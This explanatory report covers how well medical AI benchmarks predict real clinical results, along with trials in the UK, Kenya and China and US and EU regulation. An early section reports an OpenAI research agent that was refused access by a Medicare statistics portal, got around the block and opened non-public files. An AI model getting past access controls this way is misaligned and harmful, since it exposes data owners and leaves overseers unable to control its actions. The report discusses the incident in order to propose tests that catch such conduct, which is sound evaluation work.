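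Still, showing that serious errors are common takes far fewer cases than showing that they are rare. Even the bottom of that hypothetical interval, 29%, would be unacceptable for emergencies like those in the study. The study is therefore good evidence that the version tested in early 2026 was unsafe to rely on for subtle emergencies, but it can't show how often the chatbot misleads its users or how well later versions perform.

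### Harm outside the clinical answer

An agent can also cause harm while producing a correct answer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get figures from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked its access to some of the information, but the agent found a way around the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

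OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI discovered the breach only in August and told the government on 10 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). The government was also investigating why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). By November, it was planning a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

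An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this kind of failure. If the grader only checked whether the agent reported the correct spending figure, an agent that broke into the portal could get full marks, while one that respected the refusal and reported that the figure was unavailable would fail. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests should examine an agent's methods as well as its results.

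Several of the benchmarks described earlier check for some kinds of unauthorized or improper action.

| Benchmark | What it checks | Would the check catch a similar breach? |
|---|---|---|
| CHI-Bench | Whether the agent changed anything outside its case | No, if the agent only read files |
| PatientAgentBench | Whether the agent confirmed irreversible actions with the patient | Only if the judges noticed it in the log |
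| CliniCARE-Bench | Whether the agent used prohibited shortcuts | Only if the rules covered it |
| AgentAbstain | Whether the agent holds back when one detail makes acting wrong | Only if a task included an access refusal |

A more direct test would give the agent a research task, deny it access to a file it needs, and leave a weakness that a skilled attacker could exploit. The grader would check the server's log as well as the answer, and the agent would pass only if it stopped and reported the refusal. In a matching task, the agent would have permission to open the file, so an agent that always gave up would fail. By the rule of three, an agent that respected the refusal in all of 300 independent tests might still get around as many as one refusal in 100.

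## Do good scores predict results with real patients and clinicians?

The benchmarks described so far end with an answer, a note or an order in a simulated record. In real care, people have to describe the problem to the model and act on its reply before it can affect anyone's health. Studies of people can test those steps. Some measure the answers people give with a model's help, others measure clinicians' decisions, and a few measure what happens to patients.

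### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in short medical scenarios. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose a health service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

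The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots, running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which worked without the models, chose the right service about as often. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of at most about 48%.

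Much of the information disappeared in two places.

| Who names a relevant condition | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Command R+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| The model, talking with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The second row averages about 26 points lower than the first. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant supplied the missing details later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described a brain bleed in very similar words, one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

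The figure drops by at least another 34 points between the second row and the third because participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

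Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one. Where simulated users did 10 points better at choosing the service, real users did only 2 to 3 points better. Simulated users' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real users' success.

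This is a serious problem for benchmarks that depend on simulated patients, such as AgentClinic and PatientAgentBench. The experiment used only one set of instructions for the simulated user, and newer benchmarks include terse and sceptical patients, which may be more realistic. To find out, their designers would need to compare these simulated patients with real people.

The participants were paid £2.25 and weren't ill, so the study measured their answers about imagined illness rather than health outcomes. Someone frightened by real symptoms might describe them more or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked better questions could recover some of the first loss, but it would still have to get the user to accept its best suggestion.

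### Physicians with GPT-4

Physicians should be better placed than the public to judge a model's suggestions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 US physicians to work through five written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google. The cases came from real patients and presented information in stages, with questions about what to do next, such as whether to test, treat or wait. Graders scored the answers out of 100 using expert-written rubrics.

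Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 on average, and those without it scored 35.7. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, about the same as physicians using it.

The physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, almost exactly the rate at which OpenAI's length correction reduces scores on HealthBench Professional. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, the GPT-4 group's advantage shrank to 3.7 points. The rubrics also didn't penalize wrong answers, but a separate review found potential for severe harm in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

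An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues was less encouraging. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases and scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from it because they prompted it poorly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

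*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, points out that the two trials differed in their tasks, information and scoring, so the contrast doesn't prove that GPT-4 helps more with treatment than with diagnosis. Both trials measured decisions on paper, but they show that a model's own score can't be read as the score of a physician who uses it, since the two scores nearly matched in one trial and were 16 points apart in the other.

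### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of AI Consult, a tool in everyday use at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. AI Consult runs in the background of the clinic's record system. When the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

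Green means no concern, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main part of the study, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

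These ratings are based on the officers' notes, and AI Consult also changed how officers wrote them. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, could therefore come from fuller notes instead of better care. GPT-4.1's ratings of the records showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers who got constant feedback from one model may have learned to write notes that another model rates highly.

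The tool's effect also depended on how Penda introduced it. In the first month, officers with and without AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in a similar share of visits, 35% to 40%. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and told each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI Consult group, and the reduction in treatment errors reached 12.7%. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance may explain part of the change. But the model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted the difference between the periods.

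Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped write the paper.

### A randomized trial of patients' health

A later trial in the same network was designed to measure patients' health. The University of Birmingham, which helped run it, calls it one of the first randomized trials of whether generative AI improves results for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult, again running GPT-4o. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and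 July 2025 and phoned them after 3 and 14 days.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported case without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
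| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median patient satisfaction (1–5) | 4 | 4 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients seen with the tool and 24 without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

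The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, within a range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. They would have needed roughly 32,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, using the trial's own allowance for patients who share an officer.

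In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. More specific measures, including correct use of antibiotics and diagnosis of high blood pressure, showed no clear improvement.

Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credited AI Consult with helping her detect an abnormal heart sound in an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. A single case can't show how often this happens, but a child sent home with the same defect undetected might well have counted as a treatment success two weeks later.

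The reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

### A chatbot before the specialist

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that runs on a small OpenAI model. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA interviews patients on their phones for about three and a half minutes, then writes a referral report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

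The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. One group used PreA alone, another used it with staff help, and a third didn't use it.

| Measure | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of the referral report (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

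Specialists spent 28.7% less time with patients who had used PreA. They spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. PreA's reports were compared with a weak control, a report that gave only the patient's age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings.

The trial measured workflow and experience, and didn't establish whether the shorter consultations led to correct diagnoses or better health. Tao and colleagues found that the specialists' notes were similar in all groups, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying PreA's conclusions. PreA's diagnoses matched the doctors' in 66.7% of cases. In most of the remaining cases the doctor had written nothing to compare, and open disagreement was rare.

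Patients did as well with PreA alone as with staff to help them, unlike the participants in the UK study. One likely reason is that patients answered PreA's questions, so they didn't have to decide what was relevant. PreA's conclusions then went to a specialist, so patients didn't have to choose among possible diagnoses either. The UK participants lost information at both of these steps.

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues compared two versions of PreA on 300 simulated patients. Experts rated one version's diagnoses 4.67 out of 5. The other version, which had extra training on recordings of local consultations, scored 2.47 and often failed to give a diagnosis. The researchers sensibly tested only the higher-scoring version in the hospitals, so the trial can't show whether the simulation predicted which version would work better with real patients.

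### Agents in live records

None of these trials tested an agent that places orders. AI Consult reads the record and comments on it, and PreA writes a report for a doctor. So no trial discussed here shows whether a good score on PhysicianBench or CHI-Bench leads to better care. Ardic (2026) reviewed clinical AI agents and found mostly technical tests, early prototypes and conceptual work, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

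Studies of past records come closer to practice than benchmarks do, without putting patients at risk. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a model on the records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an expert clinician graded its findings. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who didn't. But it got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients.

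This system would have scored very well on a benchmark that tested only whether it could tell that a problem existed, but a pharmacist who relied on its recommendations would have had to correct something for about half of the patients. The study measured only the system's answers, because nobody changed a prescription as a result of them.

### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

Benchmarks may overstate the benefit of AI because results with patients also depend on the people and workflows involved. The UK study strongly supports this for members of the public who consult a chatbot alone. In clinics, AI Consult reduced the errors that physicians found in records, but treatment failures didn't clearly fall. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* argues that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether a proxy such as fewer recorded errors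 reflects a real outcome such as better health.

Benchmarks may also understate the benefit. GPT-4o scored only 0.32 on HealthBench, about half of o3's score, yet officers who used it through AI Consult made fewer errors. The tool only had to flag some of what the officer had missed, not run the whole consultation, and the officer could ignore bad advice. All the models in these trials are also old. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, though they doubt that gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users.

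The randomized trial in Kenya provides some evidence on how well clinicians filter advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases and partly in 573. They did not completely follow 805 warnings, and at most 82 of those fell outside the 918, so they departed at least partly from at least 723 warnings that the experts considered sound. The experts judged the officers' responses justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases.

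Clinicians provide a safeguard against bad advice, but in this trial they discarded far more good advice than bad. A better model would reduce the small share of bad warnings, but officers would still discard the good advice unless they also came to trust the model more.

For the public, the first reading is better supported, at least until someone repeats the UK study with current models. For clinicians with a tool built into their work, the evidence favours a real but moderate improvement in decisions, but the effect on health is still uncertain. Hospitals also need to know whether a model that scores higher will do better in their clinics than one that scores lower. The clinical trials can't show this because each tested a single model.

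### What a test of predictive validity would need

A test has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast a later result that matters, as an entrance exam should forecast students' grades. Some benchmark designers don't claim this for their tests. For example, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) explicitly does not equate scores with clinical effectiveness or readiness for deployment.

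The UK study is the only one described here that compared several models in the same setting. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions on its own, but participants who used GPT-4o named slightly more than those who used Llama 3, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Three models are also too few for a firm conclusion. A benchmark with no predictive value would still put three models in the right order one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five models.

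A proper test would compare more models in one setting. AI Consult would suit this well because its designers built it so that Penda can replace the model without changing the rest of the tool. The test could run as follows:

1. Researchers choose five models with clearly different benchmark scores. The top three in *InclusionMed*'s index are within 0.2 points of each other, so their order would be pointless to test, but the 22 models range from 17.5 to 49.1.
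2. They publish the order that each benchmark predicts before the trial begins. Benchmarks can disagree, and *InclusionMed* itself ranks Gemini 4 Argon first overall but Claude Opus 5.5 first for healthcare professionals' work.
3. They randomly assign officers in the same clinics to one of the five models or to none, with the same screens, instructions and coaching.
4. Physicians who don't know the assignments rate the officers' decisions, and other staff follow up the patients.
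5. The researchers check whether models with higher scores led to fewer errors and healthier patients, and which benchmark predicted this best.

The result could easily differ from the predictions. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because a warning is of little use once the officer has explained the plan to the patient. A model that scored higher but took a minute might help less than a weaker one that took three seconds. Most of the benchmarks described here don't score speed.

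Such a trial could detect differences in clinicians' decisions much more easily than differences in patients' health. If treatment errors remained in 49% of visits with one model and 46% with another, the trial would need about 4,300 rated visits per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 73,000 patients per model for the same chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%. With five models and a control group, the total would exceed the 400,000 or so visits Penda handles in a year, even before allowing for patients who see the same officer.

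Testing models with a wide range of scores also raises an ethical problem, because some officers would be given a model that the researchers expect to be worse. Penda could first run every model in what it calls shadow mode, where the tool analyses visits but shows the officer nothing. Researchers could then compare each model's warnings with the errors that physicians find, and exclude any model that gave dangerous advice. They would still need the trial to find out whether officers act on the warnings.

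A similar trial could test agents that act in medical records by having each one draft orders for a physician to sign. Researchers would count the drafts that physicians corrected, the harmful drafts they signed, and the necessary orders that the agent didn't draft and the physician didn't add. If the agents that scored highest on PhysicianBench also did best on these counts, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to choose an agent by its score.

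## What do developers, hospitals and regulators require besides scores?

Before a model can affect patients, a developer has to release it, and often a hospital has to install it. Some products also need a regulator's permission. Each of these decisions requires evidence that a public benchmark doesn't provide.

### Health scores in a model's release

Developers publish health scores mainly to describe their models. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on both versions of HealthBench in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. It also published a comparison against physicians when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians. Buyers can use such figures, but a score triggers a decision only if the developer has committed in advance to act on it.

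Developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to safeguards that depend on a model's measured abilities. The thresholds mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as the biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement tracked in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. They apply when a model becomes dangerously capable, whereas a clinical threshold would hold back a model that wasn't capable or careful enough. A model could fail to mention a crisis line every time a patient brought up suicide and still stay below every threshold in OpenAI's framework.

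### How a hospital can test a tool in stages

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in 2025 that static benchmarks aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world settings, according to Medical Device Network. A hospital can learn more about a tool, such as an agent that reads potassium results and drafts replacement orders, by testing it on the hospital's own records, then running it without letting its output affect care, then piloting it under supervision.

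The first test uses last year's records to show whether the agent can handle local codes and missing entries, and how it performs on the hospital's own mix of patients. Suppose 400 potassium results arrive each day, 20 of them low, and the agent drafts an order for 95% of the low results and, wrongly, for 4% of the others. Physicians would then see 19 correct drafts and about 15 unnecessary ones a day. In the revised MedAgentBench, 463 tasks need action and 45 don't, so the same agent would produce about 440 correct orders and only two unnecessary ones.

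Old records can also make the work look too easy, because a kidney result that arrived an hour after the potassium result is already on file when the agent runs. In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the agent receives live data and drafts orders that nobody sees. The hospital can then check whether the agent waits for the kidney result and whether its drafts arrive in time to be useful.

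Learning how clinicians respond to a model requires a supervised pilot, because they don't see the model's output when it runs silently. At Penda Health, clinical officers left fewer of AI Consult's red warnings unresolved after Penda made the software faster and coached the officers, even though the model stayed the same.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is a guideline for reporting such early clinical studies, which come between laboratory tests and large trials. Under it, researchers should describe how the tool fitted into the work, how users learned to use it, what errors occurred and what changed during the study. The guideline is meant to give readers enough detail to judge the result, and it sets no pass mark. Without that detail, a reader of the Penda study would see one average and might not realize that the tool's apparent benefit grew after the coaching.

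Monitoring has to continue after the pilot, because the supplier may update the model and the hospital's patient population may change. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends tracking near misses, failures to escalate, outdated recommendations that persist, and breakdowns when an agent hands work to staff. Ordinary reports of patient harm would miss many of these.

Suppose the agent later places orders itself, and a pharmacist reviews a random sample. If 5% of orders normally need correction and an update doubles that rate, the pharmacist would have to review about 150 orders to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That would take nearly eight weeks at 20 orders a week, or about eight days at 20 a day. The hospital also has to decide in advance who can switch the agent off and what evidence would justify doing so.

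Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinize AI tools closely, but that many questions remain about who must ensure the tools keep working. Owens considers this the vendors' job and says they don't always do it.

### Which clinical software the FDA regulates

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance issued in January, explains the exemption. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The right-hand column applies them to the potassium agent.

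| Criterion for exemption | The potassium agent |
|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory device or sensor | Meets it, because the agent reads a finished laboratory result |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Meets it |
| Supports a health professional's decision with recommendations | Meets it if a physician decides; probably fails if the agent places the order itself |
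| Lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation | Meets it only if the agent shows the results and the dosing rule it used |

An agent that corrects X-ray reports by examining the images, as in HealthAgentBench, would fail the first criterion. Software that offers only one recommendation formally fails the third, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA would still regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

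According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that exempt software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The maker doesn't need to reach a particular score or get FDA clearance.

Regulated software doesn't always have strong clinical evidence. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three had been tested on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They may have missed some trials because they relied on published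 papers and the trial links in FDA summaries, but the shortage is too large for missed trials to explain all of it.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no requirements. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments by the 19 October deadline. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

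The FDA's discussion paper rates the risk of a function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error could be. In the agency's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information in both cases.

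Companies would first benchmark their product on whichever of ten elements suited its use and risk. The table groups the elements and lists, for each group, benchmarks described earlier that cover part of it.

| Group | What the FDA would want tested | Partly covered by |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Escalating emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, recognizing uncertainty | PatientAgentBench |
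| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | HealthBench Professional, Hx2Dx |
| Generalizability | Consistency across repeated runs and rewordings; results for different groups of patients | Repeated runs of PhysicianBench |
| Agentic conduct | Safe planning, recognizing tool errors, stopping for human approval before irreversible actions | PatientAgentBench |

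These tests would be more demanding than most published ones in three ways. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the model inside it, because the two can differ a great deal, as GPT-5.4 did inside and outside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Graders, including any language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. OpenAI's own HealthBench Professional results wouldn't meet that standard because an OpenAI model graded them. Unnecessary escalation would also count as an error.

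Companies would then have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the options: tests on past patient data, shadow deployment, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study of every device. Lenz points out that the paper doesn't explain how companies should derive their pass marks. Covington points out that it doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would need.

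Sources disagree on whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Yet UpDoc (2026) announced clearance of what it calls the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. The software can adjust insulin within limits that a physician approves. The two sources may define a generative AI device differently. Innolitics describes the cleared product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the language model may not be making the treatment decisions.

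### Chatbots for the public

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee general-purpose chatbots. The agency regulates products with a medical purpose, not language models as such. A company can therefore offer a general chatbot without showing the FDA how it handles emergencies, even if many people ask it about their health.

Disclaimers would be less useful to companies under the approach in the discussion paper. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge how strongly an output directs the user based on what the output says, and adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't change that judgment. This would apply only to software that counts as a device, and the paper doesn't settle which functions do.

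US states have begun to regulate medical chatbots through medical licensing and consumer protection law. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes limits on what chatbots may do and on their use of professional titles. Some states also run programmes that allow AI-supported prescribing with human oversight. Good benchmark scores don't exempt a company from these measures, which govern a chatbot's role and who is accountable for it.

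### Medical devices and high-risk AI in the EU

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of software with a medical purpose to support their claims with a clinical evaluation. An independent organization called a notified body reviews the evidence for most such software. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable data, event logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't set a pass mark on any medical benchmark.

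Companies had asked whether both laws apply to AI medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing says a political agreement of 7 May 2026 settled that they do. The final text, adopted on 29 June according to Cooley, delays the high-risk obligations. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, these now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to *EU AI Omnibus*. Until then, the device rules still apply.

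The position could still change. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department to remove AI medical devices from the high-risk system. The proposal was still under negotiation in spring 2026.

In Europe, too, the device rules largely don't apply to general-purpose chatbots, because they depend on the purpose the manufacturer intends. The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, mainly on documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risks. These duties don't require a developer to show that a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

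### Scoring the process and the use of resources

The FDA's ten elements barely address waste, apart from unnecessary escalation. In *PLOS Medicine* in July 2026, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather propose scoring an agent's whole trajectory on three qualities. *Action appropriateness* is whether the agent takes sensible actions at the right time. *Process safety* is whether it avoids unsafe steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for reasons not to give it. *Resource stewardship* is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

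Suppose two agents order the correct 30 mEq of potassium. One places the order before reading the kidney results, so it fails on process safety even if the results are normal. The other reads them first but also orders an unnecessary kidney scan, so it fails on resource stewardship. A grader that checks only the potassium order would pass both.

Good doctors often reach the same result by different routes, so the article recommends defining a range of acceptable practice instead of one correct sequence. Designers could base the range on guidelines, expert panels, simulated consultations and, where appropriate, the care that patients actually receive. That last source needs caution, because a hospital that orders too many scans would make overuse look normal. If a benchmark rewards thrift, an agent could raise its score by skipping a test that the patient needs. Scoring safety separately would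 prevent savings from making up for an unsafe omission.

The article only proposes a benchmark, and it says that building one would be expensive. It predicts that agents will mostly support clinicians for the foreseeable future, and it proposes a stricter standard for testing those that carry out clinical work more autonomously.

### Do heavy requirements delay useful tools?

Strict rules can keep useful tools away from patients. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* names ChatGPT for Clinicians among the technologies affected by European rules. It says many healthcare providers put off even AI scribes, which write up notes during appointments, to avoid legal uncertainty. In its comments to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial tools, although it supports assessing risk based on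 a tool's independence and the consequences of its use.

If a tool works, delaying its use can allow many avoidable errors. In the first Penda study, officers with AI Consult made treatment errors in about 8 fewer visits out of every 100. If that difference reflects better care, withholding AI Consult from all of Penda's roughly 400,000 yearly visits would mean treatment errors in about 30,000 more visits a year. But the later trial didn't establish that patients' health improved, so the effect of delay on their health is also uncertain.

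Slow trials are also a poor fit for models that change quickly. At the pace of the later Kenyan trial, enrolling the 32,000 patients needed to detect a more modest benefit would take about a year, and the developer might replace the model before the results came out. Innolitics therefore argues for less evidence before sale and more monitoring afterwards. A study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the product as people use it. Innolitics has a financial interest because it sells regulatory services to such companies, but its point about changing models is sound.

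The FDA is considering this exchange. It has also begun a pilot, TEMPO, in which some companies collect real-world data without first getting the usual authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed for a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

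Monitoring finds errors only after they have occurred, so the case for lighter requirements before sale is stronger for some tools than others. A physician who has to sign each potassium order can catch many mistakes before they reach the patient. If a chatbot tells someone at home to wait with a dangerous symptom, nobody may be there to correct it, and the company may never learn what happened. Even for the potassium agent, relying on monitoring in exchange for lighter requirements works only if someone reviews enough orders to notice a change quickly.
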